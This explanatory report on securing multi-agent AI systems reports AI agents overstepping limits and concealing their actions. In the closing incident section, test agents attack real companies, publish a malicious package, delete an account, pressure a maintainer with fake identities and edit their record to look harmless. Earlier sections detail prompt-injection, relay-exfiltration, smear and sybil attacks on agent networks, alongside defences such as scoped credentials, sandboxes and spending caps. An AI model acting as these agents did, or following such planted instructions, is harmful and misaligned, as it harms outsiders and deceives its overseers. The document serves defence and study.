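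In another attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. The agent's memory held a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including an instruction to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The agent tried to follow it. Without being prompted, the agent also sent the link to another agent that the researcher had never contacted, which gave the researcher a way to reach that agent too.

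Other attacks failed. An agent refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message, and two agents rejected an e-mail claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's chat account. The two agents were right, but they checked the claim by asking that same account and then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. Their check would have given the same answer if the account had been stolen.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how often they happen. Their agents had very broad permissions, the software was buggy, and the models are older than those in current use. For deployers, how the failures happened is more useful than the number of case studies (eleven).

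Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a larger network, an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and each acted for a human user. They could post in a forum, send direct messages and trade. The platform already had reputation scores, a 30-minute delay between posts and limits on tool use.

The simplest attack was a single message describing a relay game. It told the agent to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the victims' expense, until the agents reached their action limits.

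A second attack used the network's reputation system against one agent. The attacker persuaded another agent to post a false warning about it and nudged a few more to support the warning. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments. When one agent called the thread a witch hunt, the others voted it down.

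The attacker also created three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told victims that they could confirm a supposed audit with the other two. One victim replied with summaries of its private conversations with five contacts. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. These agents had tried to verify the request, but the attacker controlled every source they checked.

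The fourth attack is the most relevant to a chain of delegated tasks. The attacker told an intermediary agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for the target and should ask about the target's setup. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the target disclosed its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. Because the intermediary had rewritten the request, a filter searching the target's incoming messages for the attacker's wording would have found nothing.

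The network also produced some defences. One agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the manifesto spread in much the same way as the false warning, so an operator could hardly rely on good advice spreading faster than bad. Microsoft Research does not report how many times it tried each attack or how the models compared, so its study, like *Agents of Chaos*, shows that the attacks can work on live agents but not how often they do.

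### Does structure matter more than the model?

If interaction causes these failures, a designer might improve safety more by rearranging the agents than by buying a better model. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) defend an extreme form of this view in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that safety depends on topology rather than on the scale or alignment of the models. Topology here means which agents see whose output, in what order, and how the system combines the results.

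They tested the claim on 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with fixed instructions, all running on the same model, played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential design, each agent saw everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The table gives the system's lowest and highest approval rates when only the order of the agents changed.

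| Model | Orders tested | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 |

Approvals tended to be lowest when the risk manager went first. Even a 21-point difference matters a great deal to applicants, and testing a single agent would not reveal it.

Bajaj and colleagues also report information cascades, in which later agents follow earlier judgments whether or not they are right. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a cascade, since four copies of one model may reach the same conclusion independently. However, the roles' approval rates were much closer together when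 each worked alone, which suggests that the effect of order reflects real influence between agents.

In the parallel design, the four agents assessed each application separately and a fifth, the judge, combined their answers. Order no longer mattered, but the small model approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Bajaj and colleagues call this functional collapse. The system has stopped assessing risk, but it looks fair because it treats every group alike. The 70B model did not collapse, approving 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones.

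The results support the claim that structure matters, but they don't show that scale is unimportant. The effect of order shrank by almost two thirds between the small model and the large ones, and functional collapse appeared only in the small one. (The table uses figures from the paper's appendix. According to the paper's main text, which gives narrower ranges, ordering effects strengthen with scale.) Holding the agents' training and instructions fixed within each comparison was a good way to isolate the effect of structure, but it cannot show that alignment matters less.

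*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) provides better evidence that structure matters. It placed an attacker at different points in networks of six agents. The attack success rate averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a network where every agent could reach every other, and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star. The ranking held across six model families, though some were much more vulnerable than others. *MESA* (2026) finds that a single corrupted channel does more damage in rings and chains than in denser networks, which offer more chances for correction. It also finds large differences between scenarios, so no layout is safest for every task.

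The opposite view is that a well-trained model behaves safely in almost any structure. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), GPT-5.4 agents completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any layout. Qwen3-VL completed 37% in a star and 20–21% in a chain or mesh, whereas Llama 70B did worst in a mesh. *ORBIT* (2026) found that safety training best predicts a model's baseline safety. Single agents completed from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 27% (Llama 70B) of harmful tasks, but Qwen's rate rose from 17% alone to 36% in a star. The two papers' figures are close enough that they may come from overlapping data, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

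I would expect both views to be partly right, because they rest on different kinds of failure.

A model can often recognise a harmful browser task from the request itself, so good training helps wherever the agent is in the network. A plausible falsehood from a trusted agent contains no obviously harmful request to refuse, so it matters more who can send it and who can check it. Microsoft contrasts Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune to prompt injection in a marketplace test, with GPT-5, which struggled in a larger network. Both the model and the setting changed, so the comparison can't show which one explains the difference.

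A decisive experiment would take versions of one base model with more and less safety training, run each in several layouts, and test them with both openly harmful requests and plausible falsehoods. The attacks would have to be strong enough that even the best version sometimes failed when alone. Otherwise the model might refuse everything in every layout, and the experiment could not show whether layout matters, which may be what happened with GPT-5.4. The differences in safety between layouts should persist as training improves if structure matters more than alignment, and shrink towards zero if alignment matters more. Until then, the purchasing company has good reason both to choose a well-trained model and to protect its orchestrator, which is at the centre of a star layout.

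### Following one payment down the chain

Suppose the workshop manager approves an order of forty filters at €11 each, less the 5% discount, for a total of €418. The first safeguard is identity. Each agent needs an identifier that other agents cannot copy and that leads back to a responsible person or company. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* showed that a display name is not enough. Open registration is not enough either, since it let Microsoft Research's attacker create three apparent colleagues. A signed identifier proves who sent a message, but the content may still be false.

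The next safeguard is a credential, a signed digital permit that states what its holder may do. It should expire, and its permissions should narrow each time an agent delegates part of the task. The table shows how this could work for the order.

| Delegation | What the credential allows | Expires after | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | Complete this order with an approved supplier for up to €500 | 14 days | One level |
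| Orchestrator to search agent | Read supplier pages and the purchasing mailbox | 1 hour | None |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Pay €418 once, for invoice 2217 | 10 minutes | None |

To delegate, the orchestrator requests a new permit from the company's credential service, which refuses any request that exceeds the orchestrator's own permit. The harness stores permits outside the model's context, so the model can't edit or leak them. Before paying, the payment tool checks the signature, the expiry time, the amount and whether the invoice has already been paid. The account number still comes from finance's list.

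Suppose the search agent accepts a fraudulent e-mail's claim that the supplier has new bank details and is owed €9,000. If it contacts the payments agent directly, the payment tool rejects the payment because the search agent has no permit to pass on. This safeguard works only if the payments agent has no standing access to the bank. If the orchestrator also accepts the claim and requests a permit for €9,000, the credential service rejects the request because the limit is €500. If the orchestrator requests a permit to pay €418 to the new account, the tool still pays the account on finance's list.

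Some errors would get through. If the supplier's invoice wrongly listed €480 and the orchestrator accepted it, the amount would be within the limit and the account would be correct. Catching this requires comparing the invoice with the order. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Microsoft Research tested credentials of this kind, so the argument for them is still based on how they work, not on measured results in these settings.

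Limits on delegation stop a task from growing out of control. If every agent can start three others, four levels of delegation allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 new agents, while two levels allow 12. A limit on depth alone would still let one agent start hundreds of helpers, so the system also needs a cap on the total number of agents and a shared budget. Microsoft Research recommends limits on hops and message rates, and quarantine for suspected outbreaks. In its relay test, action limits stopped the message only after all six agents had disclosed data.

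The harness has to count the hops, because an agent may rewrite a message and send it on as if it were new. The harness can do this by attaching a task identifier and hop count to everything an agent sends while working on a task. The "onboarding buddy" questionnaire would then still carry the identifier of the attacker's request, despite its new wording.

Separate contexts limit what each agent reads. The payments agent doesn't need the supplier's e-mails, only an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. If the harness passes just these fields, the payments agent receives no free text that could contain an instruction hidden in an e-mail. Shared memory can undo this separation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes it as a high-risk surface, because poisoned notes can cause harm later and are difficult to roll back. Separation also has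 a drawback, since an agent in a fresh context has no memory of earlier warnings. The agent that accepted the impostor in a private channel had already grown suspicious in the public one. A log of security warnings that agents can read but not edit would preserve that knowledge.

Finally, the receiving agent or its harness should check messages. Microsoft Research advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and not believing a claim merely because several agents repeat it. In the purchasing system, the search agent could mark each fact with its source, so that later agents can see that the bank details came from an unverified e-mail. Three confirmations that trace back to the same e-mail should count as one. When the sender's account is in doubt, someone must verify the claim another way, such as by calling a phone number that finance already has.

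### What a formal specification can require

Allegrini and colleagues turn some of these requirements into precise rules. They model a host agent, which corresponds to the orchestrator, and the life cycle of each subtask from creation to completion or failure. They specify 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the task life cycle, using a logic that describes how a system's states may follow one another over time. Some are safety properties, which rule out forbidden events, and some are liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. Others concern completeness and fairness.

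One safety property allows a subtask to start only after every subtask it depends on has finished. If the plan makes payment depend on confirmed delivery, this prevents the payments agent from paying early. One liveness property requires every subtask the host starts to eventually produce a result. The deadlock between the payment receipt and the delivery confirmation would violate it. This property sets no deadline, so a real system would also need a timeout.

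Writing the properties down lets developers check a design for such faults before building it, but their exact wording matters. For example, one property lets the host respond to the user only after it has invoked every subtask. The property doesn't require those subtasks to be complete, so on its own it would allow the host to report an order as finished while the bank was still processing the payment.

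The properties also place few constraints on content, so a system could perform every step in the right order and still buy the wrong filters. The host can check only what it can observe. If the payments agent belongs to another company and passes its task to a third agent without reporting it, A2A shows the orchestrator only the state of the original task. The deployer would then need the other company's logs or a contractual promise to know that the limits on delegation still held.

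## How the agent's tools, data and surroundings are made safe

Even if the three purchasing agents handle each other's messages carefully, they still read text that strangers wrote and spend real money. An inward channel brings them web pages, e-mails, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. An outward channel carries their payments, e-mails, file changes and web requests. Some operations use both channels. When the search agent fetches a price page, it receives the page's text but also sends the requested address to the supplier's server, so even an agent with read-only permission can give information away.

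Nobody can list every hostile text an agent might read, so tests of its inputs measure rates, such as the share of attacks that succeed. But ordinary code can block an agent's actions whatever the model has read, so a developer can sometimes show that a harmful action is impossible as long as that code works.

### How often planted instructions work

A deployer can start by listing the places where an outsider could plant an instruction. When Gray Swan tested the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it required that any attacker could reasonably reach such a place and that the place accepted text of any length. Suppliers' e-mails and web pages meet both criteria. The reference line on a supplier's refund is open to outsiders but holds only a few words, and finance's account list should be closed to them. The agents' stored notes are harder to classify, because no supplier can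 open the database they are kept in, but the search agent may copy a supplier's sentence into it.

Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded tasks, each up to the planted text, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's aim in its next turn. It had trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so a low success rate against another company's model may partly result from the attacker being less adapted to that model.

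*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement of such attacks, from a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one part of one source, such as an e-mail or a web page, and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to its user. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

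These figures count only the harmful actions that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the overall rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in its answer in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took harmful actions between 1% and 3% of the time. A misdirected payment costs the purchasing company the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so the overall rate is the relevant one for estimating losses. The rate of concealed harmful actions shows how often staff who read only the agent's summary would miss the problem.

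In other respects, the competition made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a fraudulent supplier could not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A supplier who exchanges several e-mails with the search agent could adapt to its replies, which the competition did not test.

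Newer models also resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement seems to have continued, since Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% per attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 for attacks that Gray Swan also took from public competitions.

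However, an attacker with a low success rate can still succeed by trying many times. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. By the formula used earlier for agents' errors, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is 10% in a hundred attempts and 63% in a thousand. The formula treats attempts as independent, but real ones aren't, since an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating a message that doesn't work.

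Attackers also don't need to know which model the company uses. When the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 were replayed on the other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Figures on real attacks are less reliable. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites data from the security firm Check Point, whose detections of injected instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detectors could explain part of the rise, and a detection doesn't show that an attack worked. Still, a purchasing system that reads hundreds of e-mails a day will probably encounter injected instructions.

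### Why filtering the input is not enough

Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, and deployers can scan incoming text for them. Both help, but even with Anthropic's probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 about one time in eight, which is far too often if these defences are all that protects a bank account. Very good test results can also mislead. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defences easily got past several with a reported attack success rate of zero. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, and it recommends continuous testing because no fixed set of controls will solve the problem.

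The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be completely cured. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares it with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. NCSC therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that attackers can trick into using access they lack themselves. NCSC advises designers to reduce both the chance and the impact of an attack, and to consider dropping the application if the remaining risk is too high. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-security agency, considers the flaw impossible to fix.

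One way to reduce the impact is to prevent incoming text from determining the agent's actions. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which the model proposes actions and ordinary code outside the model decides whether to run them. In a purchasing system built this way, the orchestrator would make a fixed plan from the manager's request before any agent read a supplier's page. The plan might be to fetch five prices, compare them and draft an order. Text on a page could supply a price but not add a payment to the plan. A supplier could still lie about the price, because the design protects the sequence of actions but doesn't check whether the data is true.

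Developers can also keep sensitive data out of the model's context. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. An agent should not be able to retrieve a record that its user can't open in the company's normal software. The retrieval system should apply this rule before the results reach the model. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then see only what the user could already see.

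The purchasing system could easily break this rule, because it works for many people. If the orchestrator has one account with the combined access of all staff, a workshop manager's request could return a director's contracts. The orchestrator needs to search with the permissions of whoever made the request.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's description is also incoming text, because the model reads it to decide which tool to use and how. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a tool that offered a random fact each day and ran alongside a legitimate WhatsApp connection, as SmarterArticles recounts. The tool was harmless at first, but its server later changed the description, which made the agent send the user's message history to a stranger through WhatsApp. Approval prompts gave no protection because the user had already approved the WhatsApp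 connection.

The demonstration shows that approving a tool by name is too weak. The harness could instead store a digital fingerprint of the approved description and code. If either changes, the harness could refuse to load the tool until someone has reviewed the change. In ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK similarly recommend an approved list that names both tools and versions, and a registry of outside components. They also recommend plain, standard descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The list should also identify each tool's publisher, since other tools may imitate the names of legitimate ones.

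A fingerprint doesn't help when a tool runs on its supplier's own server, because the supplier can change the code there without changing the description. The company has to limit what such a tool receives and what the agent accepts back. A currency converter, for instance, needs only an amount and two currency codes. If the harness accepts only a number in return, a compromised converter can give a wrong rate but cannot send the agent an instruction. Checking the result against the central bank's published rate would catch a large error.

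The agent's own settings need protection too. SmarterArticles reports that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions. This fits the results in *HarnessRisk*, where agents were most vulnerable while changing settings. The purchasing agents have no reason to edit their own configuration, so the harness can make it read-only.

### Limits on what the agent can do

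Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The expiring credentials described earlier apply this principle when one agent delegates to another, but the tool also has to check the credential at every call. ASD and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on that result. If finance suspends a supplier at 11:00, a purchasing task that began at 10:30 should not be able to pay that supplier at 11:15.

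Spending caps limit the cost of errors that pass every other check, but a cap on single payments does not limit the total. With a cap of €500, a hijacked agent could still make a hundred payments of €499. The payment tool therefore also needs a daily cap, *C*, across all agents. If someone notices the problem after *d* days, the company loses at most *C* × *d*. With a daily cap of €2,000 and a check of the bank statement every five working days, the most it can lose is €10,000. Checking every day reduces this to €2,000 without blocking any orders. Even without an attacker, an agent might split a €900 order in two to stay under the €500 cap and finish its task, so the tool should add up orders to the same supplier.

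### Why files and network both need limits

A sandbox is a closed-off space in which an agent's code runs. It can restrict the agent's access to files, network connections or both. Suppose the search agent needs the confidential quotes in its working folder. If the sandbox lets it open only that folder but contact any website, a planted instruction could make it send the quotes out.

If the agent can contact only approved sites but can read and edit every file on the machine, it might find another program's banking credentials. It might also change the settings of a program outside the sandbox so that the program connects to a forbidden site. The list of approved sites, known as a network allowlist, may itself be a file the agent can edit.

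An MCP server often runs as a separate program with its own files and connections, so a sandbox around the agent does not limit it. ASD and its partners point out that tools may also operate outside the system's monitoring. Each tool therefore needs its own sandbox, and the company should test each sandbox by attempting connections it should block. In July, ASD (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform.

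An allowlist is easy to write for the payments agent, which contacts only the bank, but the search agent has to visit many sites. The search agent also has what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": it can see private data (the confidential quotes in its mailbox), it reads text from strangers (the suppliers who write many of the messages), and it can send information out (through its web requests).

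The software firm could remove this combination by splitting the search agent into one agent that reads the mailbox without network access and another that reads the web without mailbox access. The harness would pass only item numbers, supplier numbers and prices between them. But the mailbox agent could then no longer follow a link to a supplier's price list. The harness could copy links unchanged from the original e-mail for the web agent to open. It should not accept an address written by the mailbox agent, since it could contain confidential data.

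### Actions that nobody can undo

ASD and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table shows how the purchasing company might apply reversibility.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft order | Yes | The agent acts alone |
| Place an order that the supplier lets customers cancel | Until the deadline | The agent acts alone within the caps, and a buyer sees a daily list |
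| Make a bank transfer | Only if the bank or recipient cooperates | The payment tool uses finance's account list and waits one day |
| Send one supplier's quote to another | No | The harness blocks it |

Designers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. For example, a company can cancel a payment that is held for a day, or restore a deleted file from a recycle bin. A leak can't be undone, because a rival who has learned a price will still know it, so controls on disclosure have to stop the information before it gets out.

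A delay is useful only if someone would notice the error before the payment goes through. The payments agent's own summary may hide the error, so the buyer needs to see the bank's record of the pending payment next to the original order.

### Defining where the system may operate

Tests of these controls cover only some conditions. Vehicle engineers have the same problem, since a self-driving shuttle may be safe on dry city streets but dangerous in snow. An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, it must hand over to a driver or reach a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping at the roadside.

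An agentic system's ODD should include only conditions in which someone has shown the system to be safe. An ODD for the purchasing system might look like this, with amounts and periods that the company would set from its own tests.

| Condition | How the system checks it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The request is for parts in the workshop catalogue | The order form accepts only catalogue numbers | The orchestrator returns the request to the manager |
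| The supplier has been on finance's list for at least 30 days | The payment tool reads the list before each payment | The order stays a draft until finance reviews it |
| Orders are at most €500 each and €2,000 a day in total | The payment tool keeps a running total | A buyer decides on any further orders |
| The models, tools and harness are the versions that passed the tests | The harness compares version numbers and fingerprints | No new task starts until someone repeats the tests |
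| The permission service, injection probes and logs are working | The harness sends each a test signal every minute | All payments stop and the software firm gets an alert |

Ordinary code can check every condition in the table. "No supplier's mailbox has been hacked" would be a useless condition because the purchasing company could not tell when it stopped being true. Designers therefore have to assume that a criminal might control any mailbox, which is why the account numbers come from finance. The model should not decide whether it is still inside the ODD, because a planted instruction could make it wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

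The system's response to leaving the ODD needs as much thought as the conditions that define the ODD. Stopping at once is usually safe before the system places an order, but if it stops after ordering the filters and before paying for them, the supplier goes unpaid, possibly without anyone noticing. In a better state of minimal risk, the system makes no new commitments and gives a named buyer a list of the open ones. This fits the joint guidance, which recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, and that systems keep part of their function when a component fails.

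The company can start with a small ODD, perhaps ten suppliers and orders below €100, and expand it as the evidence grows. ASD and its partners recommend deploying in phases like this and returning to tighter limits after failures.

### What the government guidance asks for

The joint guidance, published in May 2026, is not legally binding. Its main recommendation is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps this wording.

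One of the guidance's examples closely resembles the purchasing system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

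Most of the recommended measures would break this chain at some point:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and high-impact actions need credentials issued for that occasion.
- A central service checks permission for every request, and agents cannot change their own privileges.
- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in it.
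- Agents run in separate zones and cannot write to the logs.

Read literally, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks might rule out the payments agent. The company could follow the advice by having the agents prepare payments and a person send them. Or it could argue that a €418 payment is low-risk if it goes to an account on finance's list, falls under a daily cap and is delayed by a day. The guidance does not set a threshold, so the company would have to defend that argument itself. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions. If the workshop orders the same forty filters every month, the company could use a scheduled order, which has no model for an attacker to hijack.

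The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this recommendation deserves more caution. In Microsoft Research's tests, one attacker controlled all the accounts that a victim consulted. Agents that share a base model may also make the same mistakes. Approval by several agents adds safety only if they check different evidence, such as the original order and the bank's record.

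ASD has also published guidance on how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk. According to iTnews, ASD regards prompt injection as impossible to fix, so it urges organisations to put controls in the harness. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) gives more detail for organisations that test powerful agents. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of emergency shutdown, and it warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It expressly excludes production systems, but the warning applies equally to the purchasing system, since the same model would run in testing and in production.

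Other bodies have reached similar conclusions. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC called in August for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists sandboxing and least privilege among the established controls that deployers can use now in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), and says developers still have work to do on injection. This agreement makes it hard for a deployer to justify waiting for a better model before limiting access.

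### What the limits cost

The agencies explicitly prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. It is harder to establish how much efficiency an organisation gives up, because most measurements of defences count the attacks prevented but not the work lost.

CaMeL is an exception. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested it in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks, it completed 77% of them with provable security, whereas an undefended system completed 84%. The protection therefore prevented about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise have done. The loss would probably be larger for work in which each step depends on what the agent has just read, because an agent with a fixed plan can't act on useful information that the plan didn't anticipate. Sophos reports that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that none of the mainstream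 harnesses it names, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Agent, has adopted such a design. Their developers may find the loss too great or the engineering too difficult.

Choosing a model that resists injection seems to involve a much smaller trade-off. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' attack success rates with their scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3), so more capable models were, if anything, slightly harder to hijack. With so few models, the result is not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think buyers must accept a weaker model to get a safer one.

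Some limits may make agents more useful. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) presents constraints as necessary for capability, and matches the ways an agent fails without a harness to the mechanisms that address them. For example, a step limit loses no useful work when it ends a task in which the agent was repeating itself without progress. ASD notes that well-designed harnesses can achieve strong results in cyber defence with widely available AI tools. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting agents. An organisation that can show firm limits might therefore use agents for work it would otherwise not give them. These arguments are reasonable, but none is backed by a measurement of how much work a given limit prevents.

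The purchasing company can measure this by running last year's orders through the proposed rules. Suppose it placed 1,200 orders, of which 120 were above €500 and 40 were above €1,000. With a €500 cap, a buyer would have had to approve 120 orders, which would take ten hours a year at five minutes each. Raising the cap to €1,000 would save six hours and forty minutes a year but double the largest possible loss from a single wrong payment. Few companies would accept that trade. Splitting the search agent may cost more, which the company can estimate by counting the suppliers that send their prices as links.

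## The 2026 test incidents, traced level by level

In 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests attacked real companies and people unconnected to the tests. The organisations involved published accounts detailed enough to trace each failure to the model, its environment, the monitoring or the organisation running the test.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. An agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking to measure everything the model can do.

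### Four cases at Anthropic

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three cases. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September.

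Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, had built the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's files that the fictional company's staff would install a software package, which did not exist. The model spent most of the run trying to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It looked for money to pay for a phone number because it thought it needed one to register. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's system leaked its credentials,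 which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, but found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the test. It attacked the real company in four runs, and in one of them it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

The environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines for a replacement and broke into one company's system. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

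In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

| Level | What failed in Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|
| Model: Mythos 5 | It explained away strong signs that its surroundings were real |
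| Model: Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that it had permission |
| Model: research model | It decided, against most of the evidence, that the internet was a replica |
| Model: early Opus 4.6 | It hardly ever considered that its target might be unrelated to the exercise |
| Environment | Internet access was open, one target expired during the task, and one exit command did not work |
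| Monitoring | Nobody watched the runs live or reviewed the logs thoroughly afterwards |
| Organisation | Anthropic and Irregular each had a wrong idea of the internet access, and neither checked it |
| Safeguard sufficient on its own | A tested block between the exercise and the internet |

The block would have been enough to stop all four models because they used a connection that was already open. But OpenAI's models found a new flaw in an environment meant to be sealed, so a block might not stop every model.

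A working way to end the task might have prevented two of the cases. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model ended the task in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

### The UK institute's test

A few days before Anthropic's first disclosure, the UK's AISI had its own incident. The main difference, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because they needed it to download tools.

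AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

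This incident also involved the agent-to-agent level, unlike Anthropic's cases. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI was assessing the agents independently, but a public website had become a channel between them, which a review of their message protocol would not have revealed.

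A faulty prompt made the problem worse in some runs by leading the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. This can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering either, and it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

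### The false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic reported milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

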